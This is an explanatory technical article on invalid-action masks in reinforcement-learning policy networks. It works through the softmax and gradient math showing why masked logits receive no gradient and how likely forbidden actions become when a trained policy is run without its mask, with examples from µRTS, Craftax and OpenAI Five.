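# What happens when invalid-action masks are removed from a trained policy

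## What is an invalid-action mask, and what does it mean to lift one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many tasks include actions that are impossible or unwanted at a given moment, such as buying an item in a game without enough gold. An invalid-action mask is a list with one entry per action, recomputed in every state, that gives these actions probability zero before the program chooses. Designers of agents for strategy games, robotic assembly and combinatorial optimization routinely train with one. The program still computes scores for the masked actions. Lifting the mask means letting the trained program act on all of its scores, including some that training could not directly shape.

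### Policies, scores and learning

At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent (the learning program) picks an action based on the state, which is the situation at that moment. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and a new state. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents on µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The state described every square of the map, and the agent earned one point whenever a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Each episode was one game of at most 200 steps.

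A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. During training, the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, so it still occasionally tries unlikely ones. After training, an operator can have the agent keep sampling or always take the most probable action.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Its layers turn the state into a list of numbers called the shared features (128 of them in the µRTS agents), and the network uses this one list to compute a raw score, or logit, for every action. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit of action a in state s as z_a(s) = φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is the shared features and w_a is a set of weights used only for that action. Anything that changes φ therefore changes the scores of all actions.

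The softmax turns logits into probabilities: exponentiate each logit and divide by the sum.

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and an action whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.72 times as likely.

The network learns by the policy gradient, an update to its weights that raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of the others. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) starts from the usual estimate of this gradient, the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Â over sampled steps. Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely, and Â is an estimate of the action's advantage, which sets the size of the update and whether it follows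 that direction or its opposite.

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. It is defined as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes a. If the expected total is 5 points from some state, and 7 when the agent harvests first, harvesting has an advantage of 2. The advantages in a state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. The formula could use Q instead, but the advantage often makes the estimate less noisy, as the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

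The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as one of the most popular methods that learn from the current policy's own behavior. PPO runs the policy for a while, estimates the advantages, and then makes several passes over the same data. To keep those passes from changing the policy too much, it computes the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out.

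### Why most of the action list is invalid

A policy network has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of actions available to an agent varies from state to state. Huang and Ontañón give a simple example in which one state allows five actions and another allows seven. The standard solution is to list every action that is available in any state and have the network score the whole list every time. In more complex games, a larger share of the list is invalid in any given state.

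The example that writers on masking cite most is Dota 2, a team game in which each player controls one hero. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, with PPO. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each of the agent's actions has a main part (attack, move, cast a certain spell) and up to three parameters: a delay, a target unit and a position offset. There are at most 30 main actions, 4 delays, 189 units and 81 offsets, which gives up to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations.

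The figure of 1.8 million actions is a loose upper bound. In the two games that OpenAI Five played against the world champions, OG, an average of only 8.1 main actions were available at a time. The average number of available combinations ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero, or 0.4 to 4.4% of the total. Simple hand-written filters determined what was available by checking, for instance, whether a valid target was nearby or whether a spell was still recharging. The filters missed some invalid actions, so the agent could still aim an action at a unit that was not a valid target, in which case the game did nothing. The network picks the main action and each parameter from separate, much shorter lists, so it does not score all 1.8 million actions one by one.

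µRTS shows how the invalid share grows with the size of the world. The agent must first name the square of the unit that it wants to command, and in the harvesting task it usually has just two units to choose from, a base and a worker. On a 4 × 4 map a random choice hits one of them with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. On a 24 × 24 map the probability is 2/576, about a third of one percent, and that is before the agent has chosen what the unit should do.

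Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through nine floors, has a far shorter list of actions, but most of them are still invalid at any given time. Zabounidis and colleagues count 43 actions, of which 5 to 8 (12 to 19%) are valid in a typical state. A reduced version, Craftax-Classic, has 17 actions, of which also 5 to 8 (29 to 47%) are valid. Their MiniHack corridors, which are small navigation puzzles, have 11 actions, of which 3 to 5 are usually valid.

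A mask rules out invalid actions before the agent chooses. Without one, the agent has to learn which actions are invalid, perhaps with the help of a penalty for each invalid choice.

### What the mask does to the probabilities

Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four actions, all with a logit of 1.0, and a mask on the third.

| Action | Logit | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
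|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 (invalid) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In code, the mask replaces the third logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, just before the softmax. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, so the third action gets effectively zero probability and adds nothing meaningful to the sum in the denominator. Multiplying each exponential by 1 for a valid action and by 0 for an invalid one works equally well. Either way, the remaining probabilities grow by the same factor, here 1/0.75, so their proportions stay the same.

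The mask replaces the third action's logit after the network has computed it. The network still outputs 1.0 for that action, and the right-hand column would be the same if it output −5 or 50. While the mask is on, the agent's behavior therefore carries no information about the original logit, and the policy gradient does not reach that logit. The full softmax is the set of probabilities computed from all the logits, as if there were no mask. Lifting the mask means running the trained policy on its full softmax, which in this example returns the invalid action's probability to 0.25.

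### Rules and prohibitions

Each entry in a mask is a single yes or no, and designers use it both to rule out actions that are unavailable and to rule out actions that are available but unsafe. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), for example, describes masks as excluding actions that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe.

Some mask entries encode a rule of the environment. In Craftax, making an iron pickaxe requires wood, stone, iron and coal, with a crafting table and a furnace nearby. If an agent tries it without them, nothing happens and the agent gets no reward or penalty, so masking the action only repeats a rule the game already enforces.

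Other entries prohibit actions that would work but that the designers do not want. In Craftax-Classic, an agent can walk into lava, which ends the episode. The movement mask in that version blocks only moves into lava. A mask that prohibits actions for safety reasons is called a shield.

Zabounidis and colleagues put rules and prohibitions under one definition, in which an action is valid if its preconditions hold and it does not lead to catastrophe. They also argue that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one. This is true of crafting without materials, and it is true of lava because of how the game is built, but it need not be true of every prohibition. A designer may forbid an action because it earns reward in a way nobody wants, and that action may then be the one that earns the most reward. Without the mask, an agent that tries to break a rule only wastes a turn, while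 a prohibited action takes effect, and entering lava kills the agent.

### Always masked, or masked in some states

An action may be masked in every state the policy meets in training, or only in some of them. Craftax's "descend" action, which takes the agent down to the next floor, is sometimes masked. The mask allows it only when the agent stands on a downward ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. The agent can try the action in those states and learn from the result. Because all logits come from the same shared features, what it learns there can also change the action's logit in states where the action is masked.

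µRTS supplies an always-masked action. The map in the harvesting task includes an opponent whose units never move. The square under the opponent's base is on the agent's list of squares to command, like every other square, but the agent never owns a unit there, so the mask blocks that choice from the first step of training to the last. No experience of any kind bears directly on its score.

An action's group depends on the training run as well as the rules of the game. Early in training, before an agent has killed its eight monsters and found a ladder, "descend" is masked in every state it has seen. An agent that never gets that far would finish training with "descend" in the always-masked group, although the rules allow it on eight of the nine floors. To classify an action, one has to look at the states the policy visited as well as the text of the masking function.

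### Two situations that count as lifting

Sometimes the mask is removed but the environment stays the same. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask on two choices, the unit to command and the unit to attack, and then ran the same agents without it. An order to an empty square was still useless in the game, but the agents could now give one.

A mask can also be lifted by accident. SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a widely available implementation of PPO with masks, applies them automatically during learning. Outside learning, the user passes the mask as an optional argument to the function that picks the action. If the user leaves it out, the policy runs on its full softmax, with no error message. The documentation notes that masking can be "removed" this way at testing time, and warns users to evaluate their models with the special routines that supply the mask.

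In the other situation, the action itself has become usable. OpenAI Five went through a similar change with Buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game at once. When training began on June 30, 2018, a hand-written script decided when to buy back. On December 14, OpenAI handed the decision to the network. Buyback had been controlled by a script rather than blocked by a mask, but the policy was in the same position as if the action had always been masked, because it had never chosen Buyback and its choice would now have real effects. OpenAI continued training after the change, so the network could learn what the action was good for. A frozen policy would have had to rely on whatever score the action happened to have.

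Removing a mask is enough to make an action available if only a rule prohibited it, because the action would have worked all along. An agent that lacks the materials for a pickaxe, however, still can't craft one after the mask is removed. The policy's scores don't reflect whether anyone now wants the agent to take the prohibited action.

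## Why does a masked action's logit receive no gradient?

In any state where the mask blocks an action, the derivative of the policy objective with respect to that action's logit is exactly zero. The policy gradient therefore does not directly set the logit that a frozen policy uses for that action once the mask is removed.

### The derivative with and without a mask

The policy gradient multiplies an estimated advantage by the gradient of log π(a|s), where a is the action the agent took. The logarithm splits the softmax into two terms.

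log π(a|s) = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

The first term contains only the logit of the action taken. The second contains every logit, and its derivative with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ_b exp(z_b), which is simply π(i|s). So for any action i:

∂ log π(a|s) / ∂z_i = 1[i = a] − π(i|s)

Here 1[i = a] equals 1 if i is the action taken and 0 otherwise. After a better-than-expected outcome, the update raises the logit of the action taken and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. After a worse-than-expected outcome, it does the reverse. Even an untried action's logit changes, because it appears in the softmax denominator.

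With a mask, the sum in the denominator covers only the allowed actions. If π′ is the masked policy, the derivative for an allowed action i is 1[i = a] − π′(i|s), the same formula as without a mask but with masked probabilities. The logit z_k of a blocked action k appears in neither the first term, because the agent never takes k, nor the sum, so its gradient is zero. Code that replaces z_k with −100,000,000 keeps a term for k in the sum, but that term is the exponential of a constant and does not depend on z_k.

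Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) explain this differently in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*. They keep the general formula and observe that a blocked action's probability is almost zero, so the gradient for its logit, Â · (0 − π_k), is also almost zero. Replacing the logit with a constant makes the gradient exactly zero.

Huang and Ontañón calculate the gradient with and without the mask for a four-action example in which every logit is 1.0, the third action is invalid, and the agent picks action 1. The task ends after one action and always gives a reward of 1. They multiply the gradient by the total reward instead of the advantage, so the multiplier is 1.

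| Action | Probability without mask | Gradient without mask | Probability with mask | Gradient with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (taken) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 (invalid) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Without the mask, the logit for action 1 gets a gradient of 1 − 0.25, and the others each get 0 − 0.25. With the mask, action 1 gets 1 − 1/3, the other two allowed actions each get −1/3, and action 3 gets zero. The gradients sum to zero in both cases, up to rounding, but with the mask only the three allowed actions contribute to the sum.

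If the reward had been −1, the masked gradient would have been −0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. Action 1's logit would have fallen while the invalid action's logit stayed the same. Lassoued and colleagues note that training punishes a valid action that turns out badly more than it punishes an invalid one. A valid but poor action can therefore end up with a lower logit than an invalid action that the agent never tried.

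When the mask blocks an action in a state, the action's weights w_k also get no gradient from that state. This is because z_k = φ(s)·w_k, so the gradient for w_k is the derivative with respect to z_k, which is zero, times φ(s). In µRTS the agent builds an order by choosing from eight lists, and the derivation applies to each list separately. On the 24 × 24 map the network outputs 1,188 logits, 576 of them for the square of the unit to command. When only the base and one worker are available, 574 of those 576 logits get no gradient. If a square is masked throughout training, its weights never get a gradient.

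### What Proposition 1 covers

The policy gradient theorem assumes that action probabilities depend smoothly on the network's weights. Although a mask comes from outside the network and switches logits on and off, Huang and Ontañón show in their Proposition 1 that the gradient computed with the mask is still the policy gradient of the masked policy π′.

Their proof uses the fact that, in a fixed state, the mask either leaves each logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are differentiable in the weights, as the theorem requires. The proof assumes that the mask depends only on the state. If the mask changed with the weights during training, the probabilities could jump, and the proof would need another step.

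The proposition covers only the reward that π′ earns, not the full softmax, which is a different policy whenever the mask blocks something. Changing a blocked logit does not change the training objective, so in the four-action example, training does not favor an output of −5 for the third action over an output of 50. With the other logits at 1.0, the full softmax would choose the forbidden action about 0.08% of the time at −5 and practically always at 50.

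Zabounidis and colleagues note that masking also affects the layers below the logits, which produce φ(s). Because the masked policy gives invalid actions zero probability, these layers get no training signal to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. A network can therefore learn to play well under a mask without representing the rule that the mask enforces.

### What can still move a masked logit

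A zero gradient on the logit doesn't freeze the logit. The logit z_k(s) = φ(s)·w_k depends on the features φ(s), which keep changing as the policy trains on the allowed actions. If a blocked action has weights 0.5 and −0.3 and a state has features 1 and 0, the logit is 0.5. If training on other actions changes the features to 3 and 1, the logit becomes 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, although w_k has not changed. Training any other task that shares these layers has the same effect. For example, many agents train a value estimate V(s) on the same features, and that estimate doesn't use the mask.

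If an action is masked only in some states, its weights w_k also change. Craftax's "descend" receives gradient in states where the mask allows it, and the updated weights then apply in every other state. Huang and Ontañón use Adam, which steps along a running average of past gradients, so an action's weights keep changing for a while after the last state in which the agent could take it.

Weight decay shrinks weights by a small fraction at each step, whatever the gradient. If the fraction is 0.001%, a weight that gets no other update falls to 37% of its initial value after 100,000 steps. This pulls an always-masked action's logit toward zero, which can still make the action likely once the mask is removed. If the allowed actions have logits around −3, an action with a logit of 0 is about 20 times as likely as any one of them.

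An entropy bonus can also send a gradient to the blocked logit if the code computes entropy on the full softmax. The entropy H is −Σ π log π, and its derivative with respect to z_k is −π_k(log π_k + H). Suppose the full softmax gives four actions the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the third is forbidden. H is then about 0.17, and the derivative for the third logit is about +0.044. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Huang and Ontañón used, the bonus adds about 0.0004 to that logit's gradient at each step, pushing the logit up. The bonus is meant to keep unlikely actions from disappearing, and on the full softmax this includes forbidden ones. If the code computes entropy on the masked probabilities instead, the bonus gives the forbidden logits no gradient.

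Some versions of PPO also penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. When computed on the full softmax, the penalty pulls forbidden actions back toward their old probabilities. If the code masks only one of the two distributions, the divergence can become infinite, because one gives an action some probability and the other gives it none. In a forum thread, *Does KL loss make sense when using action masking in PPO?*, a user of the reinforcement-learning library RLlib reported an infinite KL term with action masks and could not tell whether the update used the masked or the unmasked probabilities. The only reply came from someone with the same question, so the cause was not identified there.

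If the code subtracts a moderate amount, say 20, from a forbidden logit instead of replacing it, the logit stays in the formula, and its derivative is minus its small remaining probability. In the four-action example that probability is about 7 in 10 billion, too little to matter in a run of 500,000 steps. But the subtraction is relative to the original logit, so if the changing features raise that logit 15 points above the others, the agent takes the forbidden action about once in 450 choices, and each time the update treats it like any other action. Replacing the logit with a constant −20 keeps the derivative at zero, although the agent might still, very rarely, take the action.

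Designers can also give masked logits a gradient on purpose. Lassoued and colleagues, who schedule jobs on factory machines, add a penalty proportional to the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to invalid actions. In the four-action example, this penalty pushes the third logit down with a gradient of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, times the penalty's coefficient. For machine breakdowns, they use the ordinary mask, which they call "gradient-free", because an outside event has blocked the action and the agent gains nothing by learning the pattern.

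### How Maskable PPO does it

At every step, the training loop in SB3 Contrib's Maskable PPO (*Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*) gets a mask from the environment, samples an action under it, and stores the mask with the state, action and reward. The update, which makes ten passes over the data by default, gives each stored mask back to the policy, so the new log-probability, the entropy and the ratio between new and old probabilities all come from the masked distribution. The default settings include no weight decay, no entropy bonus or KL term on the full softmax, and no soft mask. A masked logit can still move when the shared features change. If the action is only sometimes masked, its logit can also move when the action's own weights change. Those weights learn from the states where the action is allowed, and they keep moving for a while afterwards because the program uses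 Adam.

The entropy coefficient is 0 by default. The program estimates a KL divergence, also from masked probabilities, but the estimate is not part of the loss. The program uses it only to stop an update early if the user sets a limit.

The GitHub user rllyryan (2023) quotes the masking function in a question to the developers, *What modifications do I need to mask the inputs*. The function replaces each forbidden logit with the constant −100,000,000, so the gradient for that logit is exactly zero. It also keeps a copy of the original logits and restores them when called without a mask.

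Other libraries use minus infinity, which is the default for the *MaskedCategorical* distribution in PyTorch's TorchRL library. The gradient is the same, but entropy and KL calculations then multiply a probability of zero by a logarithm of minus infinity. That product is undefined, so the code has to handle those terms separately.

SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.maskable.policies* uses Adam for the policy network and sets no weight decay. How much the shared features φ(s) can drift depends on the type of network. When the input is a plain list of numbers, the policy and the value estimate have separate layers by default, so only the policy's own learning changes φ(s). When the input is an image, both use the same convolutional network, so errors in the value estimate also change the features used to compute the forbidden logits.

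### Naive masking

Huang and Ontañón use the term "naive invalid action masking" for applying the mask when the agent chooses an action but not in the update. The agent samples from π′, so it never takes a forbidden action, but the update uses the gradient of log π, the full softmax, which depends on every logit, including those of masked actions.

Whatever allowed action a the agent takes, the derivative for a forbidden logit z_k is −π(k|s). The push on that logit is therefore −π(k|s) · Â(s,a), and its average over the agent's choices is

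−π(k|s) · Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s,a)

The sum is zero because the advantages in a state average to zero under the policy that generated the behavior. With exact advantages, naive masking therefore has no systematic effect on forbidden logits. The average gradient on an allowed logit i is π′(i|s) · A(s,i) under both methods, so the first update is the same on average with naive masking as with proper masking.

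Real training departs from this average, partly because a single sample almost never has an advantage of zero. Forbidden logits therefore jitter with every update, each in proportion to its own probability. On a 24 × 24 map, an untrained network puts nearly all of its full softmax for the unit choice on forbidden squares, so there is a lot of jitter.

A missing or poor baseline adds a steady push to the forbidden logit. If the update multiplies by total reward, the average push is −π(k|s) · V(s). In the four-action example, where every allowed action gives a reward of 1, the forbidden logit changes by −0.25 each time, and the three allowed logits rise by 0.083 each on average. If every allowed action gave −1, the forbidden logit would rise by 0.25 instead. A learned value estimate reduces the push to −π(k|s) times the error of the estimate, so forbidden logits fall in states that turn out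 better than predicted and rise in states that turn out worse. In both cases, the push depends on how well the allowed actions did and contains no evidence about the forbidden action, because the agent has never tried it.

PPO's repeated passes also push on the forbidden logit, even with perfect advantages. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 4 have advantages of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero under equal probabilities. The first pass does not change the forbidden logit, but a step of size 0.3 moves the allowed logits to 1.10, 0.95 and 0.95. On the next pass, PPO weights each sample by the ratio of new to old probability, about 1.10 for action 1 and 0.95 for the other two. The weighted advantages no longer average to zero, and the forbidden logit gets a gradient of −0.013. Further passes keep pushing it down until PPO's limit on the ratio takes effect. Once action 1's ratio passes 1.2, its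 samples stop contributing while those of the poor actions still do, and the push on the forbidden logit can turn upward.

Huang and Ontañón compared naive and proper masking in the µRTS harvesting task, with four random seeds and 500,000 steps of training per run. They counted a map as solved once the average score over the last ten episodes reached 40 points.

| Map | Training needed, proper masking | Training needed, naive masking | Final score, proper | Final score, naive |
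|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.67% | 11.74% | 40.00 | 59.61 |
| 10 × 10 | 11.13% | 13.97% | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 11.47% | 30.59% | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| 24 × 24 | 18.38% | 49.14% | 40.00 | 38.50 |

On the largest map, naive masking needed about 246,000 steps and proper masking about 92,000. The paper's text gives roughly 12% for proper masking on all maps, which doesn't match its figure of 18.38%. Exploration doesn't explain the gap between the methods, because both sample under the mask and both found their first reward there after 0.07% of training.

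The KL divergence between successive policies was also far higher under naive masking than in any other condition, and Huang and Ontañón warn that such drastic policy changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. However, naive masking was not worse on the 4 × 4 map, where its agents learned to cross to the other side and harvest extra resources, reaching 59.61 points.

Huang and Ontañón did not test which part of the update causes the instability. The forbidden logits would explain the growing gap, since larger maps have more of them, but the experiment changed the network along with the map size. Lassoued and colleagues describe the invalid probabilities under naive masking as decaying through vanishing gradients. The formula does show that the gradient on a forbidden logit shrinks as the action's probability falls, but whether the probability falls at all depends on the errors in the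 advantages and on the repeated passes.

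## How likely does a forbidden action become once the mask is lifted?

Once the mask is off, a forbidden action's probability can be anywhere from near zero to near one. It depends on the action's logit after training, the number of other forbidden actions, and how strongly the policy prefers one of the allowed actions. Actions that were always masked are the simpler case, because their own weights never change during training.

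### What an untrained logit consists of

Most policy networks add a constant, called the bias, to the product of an action's weights and the shared features.

z_a(s) = w_a · φ(s) + b_a

A network with 128 features has 128 weights and one bias for each action. The formula from Zabounidis and colleagues omits the bias, which makes little difference because biases usually start at zero.

If action k is masked in every state, its weights w_k and bias b_k receive no gradient, so they keep their initial values unless weight decay or a loss term on the full softmax changes them. Without those, the action's logit is still computed with the initial random weights, and it changes during training only because the features change.

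The lengths of w_k and the feature vector limit how far the logit can move. The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. If w_k has length 0.01, the bias is zero and the features have length 10, the logit stays between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever direction the features point. For the logit to reach 3, the features would have to grow to a length of at least 300, even if they lined up exactly with w_k. Some networks can't produce features that long. If the features come out of a tanh function, which keeps every number between −1 and 1, then 128 of them have a length of at most about 11.3.

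Weights pointing in a random direction rarely line up with the features, so the logit is usually much smaller than the limit. Its typical size (one standard deviation) is the length of the weights times the length of the features, divided by √128 (about 11.3). With features of length 10 and weights of length 1, that is about 0.9. With weights of length 0.01, it is about 0.009.

The starting scale of the output layer therefore largely determines the forbidden logits. According to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), the official PPO code initializes all biases to 0 and uses a scale of √2 for the hidden layers but only 0.01 for the policy's output layer. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same defaults in Stable-Baselines3, the library that SB3 Contrib extends. The small scale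 became popular because it helps learning. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large set of experiments on simulated robots, recommends making the last policy layer's weights 100 times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the agent observes. That change alone improved performance on the Humanoid task by 66%. In a masked agent, the small scale also means that every always-masked logit starts very close to zero and usually stays there.

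Huang and Ontañón used orthogonal initialization with a scale of 1 for every layer. This gives each action's weights a length of exactly 1 if the network has no more outputs than features, which is true only for the 4 × 4 map, with 68 outputs and 128 features. On the 24 × 24 map there are 1,188 outputs, and the average length falls to about 0.33. If the features had a length of 10 on both maps, the typical starting logit would be about 0.9 on the small map and 0.3 on the large one. The paper does not give the length of the features, so these two figures only illustrate the effect of the weights' length.

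Training soon moves the weights of allowed actions far from their initial values. With an initialization scale of 0.01, each weight starts at around 0.0009. Adam with Huang and Ontañón's learning rate of 0.0003 can move a weight that far in about three steps if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. With 128 features of about 0.9 each, about 90 such steps raise an allowed action's logit by 3, while the weights of an always-masked action get none of these updates.

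### A worked example

The numbers in this example are calculated for an invented state with two allowed actions and k always-masked ones. Every logit starts at 0. Training raises the better allowed action's logit to +3 and lowers the worse one's to −3, while the k forbidden logits stay at 0.

The allowed logits end up equally far from zero because plain gradient steps leave their sum unchanged. The gradient for each allowed logit is proportional to 1[i = a] − π′(i|s), and these terms sum to 1 − 1 = 0 over the allowed actions. Li (2025) calls this the conservation property in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) uses it in a convergence proof, showing by induction that the logits in a state always sum to their initial total.

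Both derivations treat each logit as a number that training can adjust directly. In a network, the same cancellation applies to the output weights. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the weight updates sum to zero across actions, and conclude that the logit changes do too if the features stay fixed. Even when the features change, the sum of the weights stays constant. If the weights are initialized at a scale of 0.01, that sum starts near zero, so the logits still sum to roughly zero unless the feature vector becomes very long.

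With the mask on, the better action has probability e³ / (e³ + e⁻³) = 20.09 / 20.14, or 0.9975. Lifting the mask adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator for every forbidden action, so the forbidden actions together get

k / (20.14 + k)

| Forbidden actions (k) | Better allowed action | Worse allowed action | Each forbidden action | All forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.7% | 0.22% | 4.5% | 9% |
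| 14 | 58.8% | 0.15% | 2.9% | 41% |
| 98 | 17.0% | 0.04% | 0.85% | 83% |
| 574 | 3.4% | 0.01% | 0.17% | 97% |

The last three values of k match the µRTS harvesting task. With two units to command, the agent's list of squares has 14 forbidden entries on the 4 × 4 map, 98 on the 10 × 10 map and 574 on the 24 × 24 map.

In every row, the better action is about 20 times as likely as any single forbidden action. But when there are 574 forbidden actions, together they still take nearly all the probability. The masked policy chooses the better action 399 times out of 400 in every row, so watching it would not reveal how the rows differ.

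If forbidden actions do nothing, the agent loses time. With k = 574 it needs about 30 tries on average to pick an allowed action, so it takes about seven allowed actions in a 200-step game. If forbidden actions take effect, even the first row is a problem, because an agent that faces such a state ten times in a row has only a 39% chance of avoiding both forbidden actions every time.

More training lowers the forbidden share only slowly. To bring it down to 1%, the better action's logit would have to reach 7.2 with 14 forbidden actions and 10.9 with 574. But the policy already chooses that action almost every time, so each update is small. Li's formula multiplies the update for the chosen action by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.0025 at a logit of +3. With plain gradient steps, reaching +4 takes about seven times as long as reaching +3, and reaching +10.9 takes nearly 8 million times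 as long. Adam can get there sooner because it scales up gradients that are consistently small.

### Why Adam need not conserve the sum

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, so updates that cancelled before the division may not cancel after it. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) studied a simplified Adam with no running averages, in which each weight moves by a fixed amount in the direction set by its gradient. Their numerical search found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except in the trivial case of a two-layer network with a single unit in each layer.

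The two-action example still works under Adam, because the two actions' gradients are always equal and opposite. With three allowed actions, Adam can give a different result from plain steps. If action 1 has an advantage of 1 and the other two have −0.5, the average gradients at the start are 0.33, −0.17 and −0.17. Plain steps might take the logits to +4, −2 and −2, while the simplified Adam, which moves all three at the same speed, might take them to +3, −3 and −3. Either way, action 1 is 6 points ahead of the others and has a probability of 0.995 under the masked policy. But if 14 forbidden actions have logits of 0, their combined probability once the mask is lifted is 20% after plain steps and 41% after the simplified Adam.

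The masked policy depends only on the differences between allowed logits, but the probability of a forbidden action after unmasking also depends on how high the allowed logits are overall. Two training runs can therefore behave identically with the mask and very differently without it. Weight decay also affects the overall level of the allowed logits. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that when a network's output depends only on the differences between certain weights, weight decay makes the sum of those weights shrink exponentially toward zero.

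### Sampling or always taking the top-scored action

The percentages above apply to an agent that samples from its probabilities. An agent that always takes the action with the highest logit would choose the better allowed action in every row of the table, from 2 forbidden actions to 574, because that action's logit is 3 and the forbidden actions' logits are 0. Adding more forbidden actions would change its choice only if one of them had a higher logit than the better allowed action.

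Larger starting logits can change this. Suppose the forbidden actions' weights have length 1, the features have length 10, and each forbidden logit is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.88. The chance that at least one forbidden logit exceeds 3 is about 0.5% with 14 forbidden actions and about 18% with 574. If the better allowed action's logit has only reached 1, a forbidden action has the highest logit in 24% of cases with 2 forbidden actions and 86% with 14. If the weights instead have length 0.01, a forbidden logit is typically about 0.009 in size, so none comes near 1.

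In the µRTS network for the 24 × 24 map, the shorter weight vectors partly offset the effect of having so many actions. The forbidden logits have a standard deviation of 0.29, so one above 3 would be more than ten standard deviations from the mean. If the better allowed action had a logit of 1, at least one of the 574 forbidden actions would still have a higher logit about 15% of the time.

Random logits also raise the chance of sampling a forbidden action. The average of e^z over the normal distribution above is 1.48 rather than 1, so each forbidden action counts as about 1.5 in the formula. The forbidden share for 14 actions rises from 41% to roughly 50%.

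An agent that always takes the action with the highest logit can also get stuck. If that action is forbidden and does nothing, the state may not change, and the agent will then choose it again at the next step. An agent that samples its actions would eventually pick something else.

A forbidden action can also end up with the highest logit when the policy is trained with Adam. Under plain gradient steps from zero, the allowed logits in the example always sum to zero, so the highest of them can't be negative. Under Adam, if three allowed actions take turns being the best for long periods, each one's logit can rise once and fall twice, and all three can finish below the forbidden logits.

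### Untried actions and bad ones

In the worked example, each forbidden action is about 20 times as likely as the worse allowed action once the mask is lifted, because the forbidden action has a logit of 0 and the allowed one has a logit of −3. The forbidden actions, which are untried, might still be much worse.

When the allowed logits start at 0 and keep a sum of 0, their average stays at 0. The full softmax therefore ranks untried actions, whose logits are still 0, at the average of the allowed ones, above those that did worse and below those that did better. This ranking doesn't depend on how good the situation is overall, because advantages are relative. If both allowed actions lead to disaster but one is slightly less disastrous, training can still move their logits to +3 and −3.

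The order of the lower-ranked actions matters when the agent can't take its first choice. Lassoued and colleagues rely on this order when a machine in their factory breaks down and the agent takes the next best feasible action. This works if the agent has tried all the remaining actions in training. In the worked example, suppose the better action becomes unavailable just as the mask on two forbidden actions comes off. The agent then chooses between two untried actions with logits of 0 and one action with a logit of −3, and it picks an untried action 98% of the time.

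### Where lifting the mask does the most damage

The table below repeats the calculation for states where training has pushed the two allowed logits apart by larger or smaller amounts. The last four columns give the combined probability of the forbidden actions.

| Allowed logits | Better action, mask on | k = 2 | k = 14 | k = 98 | k = 574 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.7% |
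| +1 and −1 | 0.88 | 39% | 82% | 97% | 99.5% |
| +3 and −3 | 0.9975 | 9% | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| +5 and −5 | 0.99995 | 1.3% | 8.6% | 40% | 79% |

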